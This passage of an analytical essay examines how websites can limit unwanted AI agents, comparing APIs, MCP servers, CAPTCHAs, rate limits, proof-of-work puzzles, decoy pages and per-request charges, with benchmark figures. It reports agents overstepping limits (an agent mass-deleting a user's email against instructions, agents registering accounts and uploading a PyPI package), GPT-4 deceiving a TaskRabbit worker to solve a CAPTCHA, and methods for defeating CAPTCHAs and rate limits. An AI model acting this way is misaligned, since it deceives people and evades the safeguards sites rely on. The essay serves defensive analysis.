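| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 | 38.8%, $0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 | 37.1%, $0.11 |

For three of the four models, the browser and the API produced almost the same success rate, but the browser cost two to eight times as much. This makes a big difference to an agent that acts in bulk. If *p* is the success rate and *c* the average cost of an attempt, a budget *B* buys about

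*Bp* / *c*

completed tasks. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, $100 buys about 100 completed tasks in the browser and about 860 through the API.

The MCP servers did badly because they left out functions that the tasks needed. An MCP agent asked to order an iPad found it in the catalogue but had no function for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket. Giving agents a single general function that could send any API request closed nearly the whole gap. A company that offers few functions can therefore hold back agents, whether or not it means to.

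*The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also found that coverage matters. Success rates rose for all five models tested when agents could use the simulated websites' own APIs, which had more than 2,000 functions in all. GPT-5's rate rose from 36.5% to 49.9%, and the weakest model's from 10.1% to 22.5%. Functions that another language model had written for the same sites gave mixed results and mostly helped models weaker than the one that wrote them.

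Some evidence points the other way, though it comes from desktop programs. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 440 tasks in 18 applications. The best screen-using agent completed 59.1%, and the best command-line agent completed 48.2%. After the researchers added missing commands, the command-line result rose to 69.3%, which is an upper bound because they knew exactly what the tests would check. In *OpenComputer* (2026), screen-using agents also succeeded more often across 343 tasks, but the command-line agent took about half as long as the faster screen-using agent. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) found that MCP used more tokens than a plain command line on some tasks and fewer on others, so it has no built-in advantage in token use.

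So the first premise is mostly right about cost, but right about success only when the interface covers the task. The experiments also ran on simulated sites and test copies, where nobody had reason to keep agents out. On the live web, the browser agent may meet a bot check and the API agent may need a key, so the measured gains apply to agents that already have access.

### Does the gain reach unwanted agents?

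`book_table` works the same way for everyone who can call it. Who can call it depends mainly on the login.

A runaway agent often already has a login because its operator gave it one. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's computer and is most useful with complete access to their email, calendar and chat accounts. In February, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, watched her OpenClaw agent delete messages from her inbox in bulk after she had told it to confirm before acting. An agent like this can make full use of any API it has a key for.

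A malicious person can sign up for a key like any customer, or steal one. According to Krebs on Security, the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed online. A badly configured page could let an outsider read every key and password the agent used.

A rogue agent with no account or stolen key needs a server that lets anyone in, and there are many. In Zhou and colleagues' survey of 7,973 MCP servers, 40.55% required no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% used a fixed token or key. Most of the open servers the researchers examined more closely were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. Padilla found that 91.8% of the 414 servers he tested had no OAuth, but that figure would include servers that require an API key.

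More worryingly, Padilla found that the confirmed servers offered 687 functions that could run commands on the server with no access control. An agent looking for computing power could use such a function to run programs there for free. The server would probably be big enough for the agent's own program, but not for a large language model. The problem calls for a security fix rather than friction.

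How much the gain matters also depends on who pays. A spammer who posts in bulk, or a rogue agent running on a small stolen budget, can do several times as much if each task costs a fraction of what it would through a browser. The saving would have made little difference to the PyPI agent, whose testers paid the bill.

### Did unwanted agents already have a route that was just as good?

The 2026 incidents give the third premise little support. The PyPI agent and Claude Haiku both used ordinary web forms, and most of the break-ins came through security flaws. The AISI case is less clear, because an agent can propose a code change on GitHub through either the API or the web pages.

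Some of the ways software can use a site are also much older than today's agent-friendly designs. Programmers normally upload packages to PyPI with a command-line program. PyPI couldn't remove command-line uploads without blocking those programmers, and an agent that can use a command line can upload packages the same way, without MCP.

Agents often ignore the interface made for them. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), agents that could use either MCP functions or the screen called a function on fewer than one task in five. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), only 6 of 21 runs relied exclusively on the MCP functions the researchers had attached. Two set-ups without MCP used ordinary command-line tools and completed all their runs in that study's main comparison. The study covered a single software task, so it is limited evidence about websites, but it suggests that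 removing MCP wouldn't stop a capable agent. Missing documentation may not stop one either. When Bechard and colleagues' command-line agent ordered the iPad, it first sent requests to wrong addresses, then tried others until one worked.

The premise that agent-friendly interfaces make things easier for agents looks weaker than it did two years ago. *Beyond Browsing* (2024) found that agents with API access beat browsing agents on most of the websites it tested, but the best models of early 2026 did about equally well both ways, though browsing was still more expensive. On ServiceNow's 330 tasks, the API agent solved 55 that the browser agent failed, and the reverse happened on 51. Chance accounts for some of these differences, but an agent with both routes can probably do somewhat more than an agent with one.

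The third premise is plainly true in one situation, where the restaurant puts a CAPTCHA on its booking page but accepts MCP bookings from anyone. The MCP server is then a way around the CAPTCHA. The restaurant can avoid this by requiring a comparable check in both places, but different teams may well be responsible for running the website and adding the MCP server.

### What control does a structured interface add?

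The best defence of these interfaces is that they let a service control each agent separately. The restaurant can give the agent a token that covers viewing and making bookings, and nothing else. If the agent tries to download the guest list, the server refuses. Every call includes a function name and a token, so the restaurant can see from its log that one token has booked 40 tables since noon. Since July, requests have also carried the function's name in a header, so a filter in front of the server can count `book_table` calls without reading the rest of the request. If something goes wrong, the restaurant or the user can revoke that one token while the user's own login keeps working.

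A service can log what an account does and suspend it, which it can't do on a page that requires no login. But users who want help with a page behind a login often give the agent a browser in which they are already logged in, which Jesus and Morrison call an arguably unsafe workaround. The agent can then do everything its user can do, and the service has trouble telling the two apart. WebMCP shares part of this problem. Galilee, Papper and Galloni explain in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that it lets a web page offer functions to an agent inside the user's browser, where they run with the user's existing login. The agent can at least call named functions instead of guessing what buttons do.

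Narrow tokens would help most against runaway agents. Yue couldn't stop hers from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. If it had reached her mailbox with a token that didn't cover deletion, the mail service would have blocked any deletion, regardless of how the agent interpreted her instruction to confirm first. She could also have revoked the token from her phone, if the mail service allowed that.

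GitHub already separates permissions in this way. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that oversees MCP, describes a GitHub set-up for agents in which the MCP server can only read. A separate job with its own permissions makes any changes, and a list sets which functions an agent can see.

These controls have limits. When a server refuses a request for lack of permission, it should name the missing scope, and the agent's software should then ask the user to grant it. A user who approves everything gets no protection. The Model Context Protocol rules also recommend that a person always be able to refuse a call, but the agent's software has to provide that option, and a rogue agent can run software that leaves it out. A malicious person with a paid account and a valid key passes every check until somebody notices the misuse.

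Insecure logins are another weak point. Zhou and colleagues found at least one security flaw in every one of the 119 OAuth servers they could test fully, and many of the flaws could let an attacker take over accounts. They started with 2,428 servers that used OAuth and dropped those that blocked or broke their tests, so the rest may be more or less secure. Flaws like these undermine the case for structured access, because the token is supposed to show whose agent is calling.

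The biggest weakness of these controls is that they apply only to agents that use the interface. An agent that the API refuses can try again on the web page, much as Claude worked around the demand for a token or a fee. A carefully restricted API therefore offsets the gain only if the same action is at least as hard for software on the web page as through the API; otherwise, the restrictions affect only the well-behaved agents that accept them.

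### What if the server requires no login?

Without a login, a server loses most of its defence. It has no token to limit or revoke, and its log holds only an IP address and an unverified name. An operator can get around a cap on requests per address by using many addresses, which is a form of Sybil attack. The booking number also becomes a security problem, because anyone who has it can change the booking. The Model Context Protocol rules advise servers without a login to use long random numbers that expire.

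The fourth premise holds in this case. The restaurant's open MCP server controls agents no better than an anonymous web form would, and each booking probably takes an agent less work. Anyone can also request a complete list of what the server can do.

A login requirement deters unwanted agents only to the extent that accounts are hard to get. Krebs on Security describes Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum that one developer had his OpenClaw agent build for other agents. In less than a week it had more than 1.5 million registered agents and just over 100,000 messages, which suggests that most of the accounts never posted. The number of registered agents also doesn't show how many separate owners they had. If software can open accounts that fast, limiting each account to two tables won't stop agents from booking up the restaurant on a Friday evening.

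MCP's own registration system is easy to confuse with this. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues found, 1,118 advertised a way for new programs to register automatically. This lets an unfamiliar agent program start the login process, but a person normally still has to log in and approve access. The July revision is phasing out this method in favour of one in which the program identifies itself by the web address of a file describing it.

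### Reading and acting

The four premises apply much better to interfaces that let agents take actions than to interfaces that only deliver text. An llms.txt file or a plain-text copy of a page lets an unwanted agent read what was already public using fewer tokens. Cloudflare found that serving pages as plain text cut token use by up to 80%. When it tested an agent on technical questions, the agent used 31% fewer tokens and reached the right answer 66% faster with Cloudflare's documentation than with the average of other large sites. Cloudflare sells tools for this, so these figures are probably on the favourable side.

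Making pages easier for agents to read can do harm by increasing how much they read, and publishers have good reasons to object to mass copying. But scrapers could already copy those pages without an agent-friendly interface. Galilee and colleagues report that much of the traffic from well-behaved bots is repeat fetching of pages that haven't changed, so a format that takes fewer resources to serve may even reduce the load on a site.

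Acting is different because each successful action affects someone else. Forty bookings under invented names can cost a restaurant an evening's income, and one malicious package can infect every computer that installs it. Discovery files are only text, but an agent can use them to find functions such as booking a table or publishing a package. Leaving these files out would be a weak defence, since agents can find the addresses by trial and error. Fewer than 15 sites publish the two newest kinds, so those can't have made much difference so far.

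A read-only interface still needs a login if it exposes private data. One of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined was meant for a company's internal use, but it let anyone look up more than 5,000 customer records, with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

Bechard and colleagues advise platforms to let software do through the API anything that a user can do on the screen. Following that advice has almost no downside for the restaurant's menu and opening hours. For bookings, the API should also apply the same checks as the web page. If a restaurant requires a phone number or a deposit from people who book on its page, it should require the same from an agent that calls `book_table`.

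## Can CAPTCHAs still tell agents from people?

Many web pages use a CAPTCHA as the check that a restaurant would have to match in its API. Anyone who puts one on a booking page assumes that customers can still do something agents can't.

### A test built on an unsolved problem

*CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security*, a 2003 paper by Luis von Ahn and colleagues, defined a CAPTCHA as a program that generates and grades tests that most people can pass but current computer programs can't. The program therefore has to produce puzzles in bulk, along with their answers, without being able to solve them itself. Distorted text works because the program can pick letters at random and then warp them, so it already has the answer that a program given only the warped picture would have to work out by reading it.

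A CAPTCHA's security depends on a problem that AI researchers haven't solved. Von Ahn and colleagues saw a benefit either way, because either the test keeps programs out or someone advances AI by writing a program that passes it. But only the first outcome helps a website owner. As AI improves, fewer problems are suitable for the test, and people don't get better at puzzles to compensate.

Designers moved from distorted text to pictures, and people built specialised programs to solve those too. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) cites a well-known 2016 attack that solved 70.78% of the picture challenges in Google's reCAPTCHA v2, years before general-purpose agents could use a browser.

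An agent can also get past a CAPTCHA by finding a person to solve it. In a safety test that OpenAI described when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. GPT-4 relied on a researcher to operate the browser, but the episode shows that a solved CAPTCHA doesn't prove the visitor is a person, since someone else may have solved it. A user can also solve one for an authorised assistant, while a rogue agent has no user to ask and would have to pay or trick someone.

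### Visible puzzles and invisible scores

A visible CAPTCHA interrupts the visitor with a task, while an invisible one runs in the background and estimates how likely it is that software is in control, based on the browser and the visitor's behaviour. Google offers both. Its reCAPTCHA v2 shows a checkbox and often a grid of pictures, and v3 gives the site a score between 0 and 1 for each request. The site's owner decides which scores are good enough and what happens to the rest. Salman and Bicakci report that sites still prefer v2 because the verification is explicit and easy to build into a page.

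Invisible scoring relies on signs of automation rather than on a puzzle that software can't solve. Browser automation programs can leave traces that anti-bot systems look for, and an agent may move the mouse in ways that people don't. Kang and colleagues recognised agents from their traffic, which suggests that a site could spot an agent even if it solves every puzzle, though one altered to escape detection might be harder to catch.

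A site owner who relies on a score has to choose a threshold for blocking visitors. A strict threshold blocks more agents, but also more people with unusual browsers or habits, who may never learn why they were turned away. Even a score that perfectly separated agents from people would treat an assistant booking one table for its user the same as a bot booking forty.

### How well do agents solve the puzzles?

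In 2025, the strongest agents solved only around 40% of Open CaptchaWorld, a collection of 225 puzzles of 20 types. *CaptchaMind* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as far below human performance, but the figure is now out of date.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle. Each agent saw the page, clicked, dragged or typed, then saw the result, and repeated this until it submitted an answer or ran out of time or steps. The table gives rounded success rates for four of the models on pages containing only the puzzle.

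| Puzzle | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing out distorted text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving a slider into place | 98% | 92% | 69% | 48% |
| Picking pictures of a given category | 98% | 73% | 98% | 63% |
| Rearranging a board | 63% | 88% | 62% | 28% |
| Clicking icons in a given order | 56% | 28% | 25% | 22% |
| Average of all ten types | 90% | 74% | 70% | 35% |

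The original CAPTCHA, distorted text, no longer stops any of these four models. Puzzles that require clicking icons in order still stop most of them most of the time. For a site owner, the average therefore matters less than how well the best available agent does on the puzzle their site uses. An agent that doesn't need an account on a specific site can also look for one with an easy puzzle, just as the PyPI agent looked for an email provider that asked for nothing.

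The 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 probably overstates how well it would do on live sites. Success rates fell when Song and colleagues put the puzzles on cluttered pages with decoys, and fell further when the benchmark accepted a correct answer only if the agent's recorded actions fitted a genuine attempt at solving the puzzle. This check partly resembles invisible scoring, but Song and colleagues didn't try to reproduce a full commercial bot detector.

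*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people, using 4,000 test puzzles of 20 types. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 solved between 49.4% and 69.2% of them, while two human annotators solved 94.1% through the same interface. Two people are a weak basis for a human baseline, and an ordinary customer on a phone might well do worse.

Models trained to solve CAPTCHAs do better than most general models. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on their puzzle types, and it solved 70.5% at the first attempt, slightly more than the best of the three commercial models. Wang and colleagues found a bigger gap on their own set of eight types of artificial puzzle, where six commercial models scored between 34% and 47% and a small trained model scored 82.9%. The trained model also solved 71.0% of puzzles taken from real websites. A malicious person can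 prepare a specialised solver in advance, but a runaway agent will more often have to rely on the model it runs on, so a puzzle may delay it for longer.

Some of the failures have little to do with vision. Before training, Zhang and colleagues' small model averaged 56.6% on the four puzzle types that submit automatically once the visitor acts. It never scored above 0.5% on the 16 types with a submit button, mostly because it didn't get as far as pressing the button. Training fixed nearly all of this problem. A low benchmark score can thus mean that an agent is bad at operating web pages, which developers have strong commercial reasons to fix whether or not they care about CAPTCHAs.

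Most of the models in these tests date from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have replaced them. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) mentions unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra solved all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game made of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs. One reader commented that they couldn't get past level 4.

### Puzzles that exist only in motion

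One recent design still separates people from agents almost perfectly. In *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made three-second videos of moving dots. Some dots form a target, such as a four-character text, a rotating object or a walking or gesturing figure, and the rest form a background that moves differently. The target is nearly impossible to make out in a single frame, but people see it at once when the video plays because human vision groups dots that move together.

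The visitor picks one of six answers. People got 99.6% right on a set of 600 puzzles, compared with 93.3% on Open CaptchaWorld, so this design seems easier for people than the older ones. The best agent got 16.8% right, about the same as the 16.7% expected from guessing. The researchers compared the videos with versions they made without the moving background and found that the camouflage caused most of the difficulty, rather than the browser or the answer format.

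It is unclear how long this gap will last. The agents viewed the page through screenshots, which is a poor way to watch a video, and a developer could change that for reasons unrelated to CAPTCHAs. The researchers present the gap as a measurement of current agents and don't claim it is permanent. They also didn't test software built specifically for these videos, which is the kind of software that has beaten the earlier designs. The puzzles rely entirely on vision, so a site that used them would need an alternative for blind visitors.

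### Two agents at live CAPTCHAs

The incidents of summer 2026 include two cases of agents meeting CAPTCHAs on real websites, and the press drew opposite lessons from them.

In AISI's test, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol was trying to make a server on its test machine reachable from the internet. According to iTnews, which draws on AISI's technical report, the agent registered accounts with six providers of domain-name and tunnelling services and got past four CAPTCHAs in the process. OpenAI (2026) confirms that the model registered accounts with such providers, but neither OpenAI (2026) nor AISI's summary of the incident mentions CAPTCHAs. The figure of four therefore depends on the iTnews article, which doesn't specify the type of puzzle or how often the agent failed before it passed.

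The other case is Mythos 5's run at PyPI. Anthropic published the transcript on 9 September 2026, and the data scientist Colin Fraser noticed how much of it was about the sign-up page's bot protection. *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs* (Dellinger, 2026) describes a model that could attack company networks but not "solve a CAPTCHA efficiently". *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) describes the model as "stumped".

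InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the struggle most fully. The agent read a distorted-text CAPTCHA correctly, as the HLL results suggest it would. Then it met picture puzzles from the company hCaptcha, in which it had to find the odd animal out, and spent a long time comparing nearly identical crocodiles and frogs. In the passages of Dellinger's article that Schneier quotes, it kept re-examining the same images, doubted its conclusions and eventually realised that the challenge had expired. At one point it didn't notice that the puzzle had opened in a new window. All this took up hundreds of pages of a 1,022-page transcript.

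The site kept refusing the agent even after it had learned to solve the pictures, because it reasoned for more than two minutes and its pass had expired by the time it sent the form. The time limit was therefore at least as much of an obstacle as the puzzle. Benchmarks that report only the share of correct answers don't measure this delay. Solvers that reason at length are often slow: Salman and Bicakci cite one research system that takes over 100 seconds per puzzle and another with a median of 21.8 seconds. Sites could easily exploit this for now by shortening the limit, but that would also shut out people who need longer, and models are getting faster.

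But according to InternetUA, the agent then sped up its routine and got through, a detail the headlines leave out. Anthropic's assessment confirms that it got its account. If the press has read the transcript correctly, the CAPTCHA probably accounts for a good part of the roughly 840 actions between the end of the agent's search for a phone number and the upload of its package. That would make it one of the most time-consuming barriers in the chain.

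The two cases therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. Both agents got their accounts, one apparently with ease and the other after enormous effort. The models and sites were different, so nobody can tell from these cases whether GPT-5.6 Sol is better at CAPTCHAs or met easier ones. The published cases probably also make CAPTCHAs look weaker than they are, because an agent that gives up at a CAPTCHA doesn't cause an incident to investigate.

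### Why failing half the time isn't enough

Suppose an agent solves a puzzle with probability *p* at each attempt, and the site lets it keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the probability that it passes at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The arithmetic is the same as for the email providers, except that the agent tries one site repeatedly instead of trying many providers. An agent that fails half the time has an 87.5% chance of getting in within three attempts and an almost 97% chance within five.

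| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| One in six (guessing at the motion puzzles) | 17% | 60% | 84% | 97% |
| 40% (best agents on Open CaptchaWorld) | 40% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

So even the 40% rate in 2025 offered little protection on a site with unlimited retries. The row for the motion puzzles is more surprising, because an agent that sees only dots and guesses at random would probably get through within ten attempts.

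Real attempts aren't independent. In Zhang and colleagues' CaptchaArena results, their trained model solved 70.5% of the puzzles at the first attempt. The formula predicts that it would solve 99.8% within five attempts, but it solved 86.0%. It failed some puzzles every time, presumably because whatever caused the first failure also caused the later ones. However, all five attempts were at the same puzzle, and a website usually serves a new one after a failure. The model's five-attempt success rate on a live site would therefore lie between 86.0% and 99.8%, and closer to 99.8% if the site mixes easy and hard types.

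Retries also have to be cheap, and they are. If each attempt costs *c*, one pass costs on average

*c* / *p*

Salman and Bicakci report a cost of about 2.4 cents per attempt for one research solver. At a 50% success rate, the agent's operator would pay about 4.8 cents per account to get past the puzzle, only twice the price of a single attempt. At a 1% success rate, an account would cost $2.40, and a spammer who wanted a million of them would have to reconsider, but none of the strong models tested in 2026 has a success rate nearly that low on the common types of puzzle.

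People sometimes need retries too, so allowing fewer attempts would block some of them along with the agents. The two annotators failed 5.9% of the CaptchaArena puzzles. At that rate, a site that allowed one attempt would turn away about one person in 17. With three attempts, nearly everyone would get in, but an agent with a 69.2% success rate would also get in 97% of the time.

A site can instead ask for several correct answers in a row, which works well when people rarely fail. With three motion puzzles in a row, 98.8% of people would pass on the first attempt, compared with less than 0.5% of guessing agents. An agent that kept guessing would have a 37% chance of getting in within 100 attempts, but the site should notice that many failures. With three CaptchaArena puzzles in a row, only 83% of people would pass on the first attempt, and the best commercial model would pass 33% of the time.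 That model would need three attempts on average, so the site would delay it by only a few minutes while annoying many customers.

The number of failures may be more useful to a service than the final pass. A person has usually given up by the tenth failed picture puzzle, while the PyPI agent kept going for hundreds of pages. A registry could record how many attempts each new account needed and hold the first upload from accounts with the most attempts until someone reviews it. This would work only on agents that keep the same address and browser session between attempts, because the count restarts for a visitor that appears to be new.

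## What can rate limits, computing puzzles and charges achieve?

An agent can also escape a rate limit by returning as a new visitor, but in this case the service can calculate how many new identities the agent would need and roughly what they would cost.

### The token bucket

Many services enforce their limits with an algorithm called the token bucket. The service keeps a counter, the bucket, for each identity (an account, API key or IP address). A full bucket holds *b* tokens, which here are units of counting, not access tokens or pieces of text. Each request uses up one token, and the service adds *r* tokens an hour until the bucket is full again. If the bucket is empty, the service refuses the request, usually with the status code 429, "Too Many Requests". This lets a person open twenty pages in quick succession after a break, but not keep up that pace all day.

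In *t* hours, one identity can make at most

*b* + *rt*

requests, which is the full bucket at the start plus every token added since. With *k* identities the maximum is

*k*(*b* + *rt*)

The value of a rate limit depends on the price of a new identity. Suppose a site allows each identity a burst of 20 requests and adds 60 an hour, which is the hourly rate GitHub allows each IP address without a login (*Rate limits for the REST API*). One identity can then make 20 + 60 × 24 = 1,460 requests a day, so an agent needs 685 identities to fetch a million pages in a day. These cost $68.50 at 10 cents each and $13,700 at $20 each.

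Patience lowers the bill. Over 30 days each identity can make 43,220 requests, and 24 identities are enough for the same million pages.

A site can make its rate limits harder to evade by applying them per account instead of per IP address, provided that accounts are hard to get. GitHub's *Updated rate limits for unauthenticated requests* (2025) announced new limits on anonymous requests after an increase in scraping, while developers who log in kept higher limits.

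A service can also set a separate limit for each function. A restaurant could allow thousands of requests for its menu but only a few `book_table` calls. Amazon Web Services offers such limits in its API Gateway, which uses a token bucket. *Throttle requests to your HTTP APIs for better throughput in API Gateway* warns that the limits are targets and not guaranteed ceilings. They are good enough to keep a server from being overwhelmed, but they can't guarantee that an action never happens twice.

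### How crawlers got around address limits at kernel.org

Kernel.org, which hosts the source code of the Linux operating system, has tried most of the simpler defences against crawlers. It's FOSS's *AI Crawlers Are Bleeding The Linux Kernel Repo's Compute Power* reports that blocking individual IP addresses worked until the crawlers spread across whole ranges of addresses. Kernel.org then blocked entire networks, which worked until the crawlers moved to millions of home and mobile connections.

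This is a Sybil attack on a per-address rule. In a Hacker News thread started by the user semiquaver, one commenter describes the pattern as four or five requests from an address that then never appears again. A cap low enough to catch such an address would also block human readers.

Kernel.org then put a computing puzzle in front of its pages. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who helps run the site, disliked the idea but thought the other options, such as depending on a particular vendor, were worse.

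### Proof of work

Kernel.org's puzzle comes from Anubis, an open-source program that stands between a website and its visitors. It uses proof of work, which means that the visitor's computer must do a calculation that is slow to carry out but quick to check:

1. The server sends a random string of characters.
2. The visitor's browser adds a number to the string and computes the SHA-256 hash, a fixed-length code that looks random and changes completely if the input changes at all.
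3. The browser tries one number after another until the hash starts with *d* zeros. Each digit of the hash has 16 possible values, so this takes 16ᵈ attempts on average.
4. The server checks the winning number with a single hash and issues a pass, which by default is valid for seven days.

The site's owner chooses the difficulty, *d*. The table gives the average solving time at three hashing speeds. Semiquaver measured about 100,000 hashes a second in the browser of an iPhone 17. The other two speeds are rough assumptions from *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (Zakaria, 2026), which are 500,000 a second for an ordinary browser and 50 million for a program written to solve the puzzles.

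| Difficulty | Average attempts | iPhone browser | Ordinary browser | Dedicated program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the default) | 65,536 | 0.7 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 10 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 2.8 minutes | 34 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

Each step up in difficulty multiplies everyone's work by 16, so the dedicated program stays 500 times faster than the phone at every setting. A fault in the phone's browser probably causes some of that gap, because a much older iPhone was about as fast, and one commenter's three-year-old laptop solved difficulty 6 in 8 seconds. When semiquaver had an AI system write a dedicated solver for the same iPhone, the solver ran about 2,000 times faster than the browser.

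Computing puzzles take a server farm very little computing time to solve. In *Anubis*, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy counted 11,508 GitHub users who had starred the project and assumed that each ran a protected site. On that assumption, a cloud machine from Google's free tier could solve the puzzles for all of those sites in about six minutes and get a week's access to each.

Solving a million hash puzzles at half a second each takes 139 hours of computing, which costs only about $14 if a machine rents for 10 cents an hour. Defenders of proof of work, however, argue that small amounts of computing add up. *NGCaptcha* (2025), which combines a picture test with a hash puzzle that takes a browser one or two seconds, argues that even half a second per solution would be a considerable burden in a large campaign.

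Better puzzles could narrow the gap between phones and servers. Several commenters point to the cryptocurrency Monero, whose puzzles need a lot of memory and give specialised chips little advantage. But even if servers had no advantage, a puzzle short enough for people to tolerate would be cheap to solve on rented computers. A two-second puzzle would cost about $56 per million solutions.

Yet Anubis does stop a lot of traffic. Ryabitsev-Prime estimated that Anubis and some filtering of implausible requests together blocked about 45% of requests, which still left around 7 million bot requests a day. Borisov later reported in *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests* that Anubis blocked about two-thirds of the 6 million daily requests for one type of page. The most likely explanation is that many crawlers can't run the puzzle's code at all, so it stops them however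 little computation it requires.

That kind of protection lasts until somebody adds a solver. Ryabitsev-Prime found that bots had begun passing difficulty 5, and that at difficulty 6 only very patient people could use the site. AI agents also make solvers much easier to write. When Zakaria asked one to read the kernel mailing list, it ran into Anubis and wrote a tool that solves the puzzle and imitates Chrome's network traffic.

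A site can make proof of work more effective by combining it with a rate limit. Anubis ties each pass to an IP address, so a crawler whose address is banned has to solve another puzzle from a new one. The puzzle therefore adds to the price of each address, but only by about a thousandth of a cent even at difficulty 6, based on the dedicated program's figures.

### Puzzles that use up a language model's tokens

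Kumar and colleagues designed their reasoning gates as an alternative to hash puzzles, which anyone with graphics chips or a network of hijacked computers can solve cheaply. Generating text with a language model costs far more than computing a hash.

A site sends an agent *n* puzzles and grants access if it solves at least *m* of them. The puzzles must take little computation to make, a lot to solve, and be instant to check. There must be billions of different ones, with no shortcut through a web search, a solver program or hired workers. The site must also be able to adjust the difficulty so that legitimate agents with weaker models can still get in.

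In one easy puzzle, the first letters of the five answers spell "isles". The clues describe the epic about the siege of Troy (Iliad), the layering of social classes (stratification), a straight path in geometry (line), the fieldwork method of anthropologists (ethnography) and the study of human society (sociology). Harder puzzles have more clues and rarer words. The site has a language model write the puzzles in advance from randomly chosen words and subjects, and stores a hash of each answer for checking.

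On the hardest puzzles, the model DeepSeek R1 used about 46,000 tokens (pieces of text) to reach a correct answer, 9.2 times as many as the site's model used to write the puzzle. The average ratio for reasoning models was 6.4. Showing models many solved examples raised their accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Training them on the puzzles gave mixed results and did not noticeably reduce the number of tokens they used.

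At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 46,000 tokens cost 46 cents. That is tens of thousands of times the price of an Anubis pass, enough to discourage a spammer who needs many passes. But the tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and an agent can send the puzzle to whichever model solves it most cheaply.

The puzzles were harder for people than for agents, the reverse of what a CAPTCHA is meant to do. Two of ten people solved enough puzzles without internet access and six of ten with it, after about 11 minutes. Agents succeeded every time, in two and a half to five minutes through a browser and in 17 to 30 seconds through MCP. A site would therefore need a separate way in for people, such as a login, but an agent with an account could use that too.

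The larger problem is the cost to the site. With Anubis, the server computes one hash to check an answer, while the visitor computes thousands to find it. With a reasoning gate, the agent spends at most about nine times as much as the site, and only if it tries to solve the puzzle. If the site generates a new puzzle for each visitor, someone could request a million and answer none, which would cost the site $49,000 at 4,900 tokens per puzzle and the same token price. Reusing puzzles would save money but let agents store the answers. Kumar and colleagues concede that generating puzzles currently costs too much, and expect large companies to supply them as a service.

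*Perceptual Gaps* (2026) proposes a variant that uses text pictures and overlapping audio, and would be easy for people but expensive for models. The paper hypothesizes this cost but does not measure it.

### Decoy pages

A decoy is meant to make unwanted software waste resources. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) introduced a system that adds hidden links to a page when Cloudflare suspects that a scraper is visiting. The links lead to a network of AI-written pages that contain real scientific facts but nothing from the site itself. Cloudflare generates the pages in advance, so serving them takes little computing. It prefers this to blocking because a block prompts the scraper's operator to try something else.

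The decoys also help detect bots. People can't see the links, and Cloudflare reasons that nobody would go four links deep into irrelevant text, so it adds any visitor that does so to its list of known bots. This is probably more useful than wasting the bots' computing power. Cloudflare gives no figures for either effect, and it acknowledges that bots have learned to look for hidden links.

Decoys work best against crawlers that follow every link. An agent sent to publish one package has no reason to open a decoy page about biology, and if it does, it can go back. An authorised assistant that reads the page's code might also follow a hidden link by mistake and end up on the list.

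### Charging for each request

The web's original designers reserved status code 402, "Payment Required", for payments, but almost nobody used it for decades. A protocol called x402 now uses it. In the example from *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026), an agent requests data from a weather service and gets a 402 reply with a price of 0.01 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the US dollar. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation, records the payment on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and covers the transaction fee. The service then sends the forecast. The paper also describes attacks at every stage, including one in which the agent pays and receives nothing.

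Cloudflare launched a related scheme, pay per crawl, as a private beta in July 2025. A site's owner can let a crawler in free, charge it a set price per request or block it. So far most crawlers seem to ignore requests for payment. Sites on Cloudflare's network send more than a billion 402 ("Payment Required") replies a day, and the company admits that these "too often go unheard", partly because there is no standard way to answer them.

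*Content Independence Day, one year on*, Cloudflare's own review by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, counts more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023 but says licensing is still mostly made to order. Cloudflare is now moving from pay per crawl to pay per use, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare ties AI payouts to citations*. That may pay publishers more fairly, but a charge that depends on later use does less to slow the request itself.

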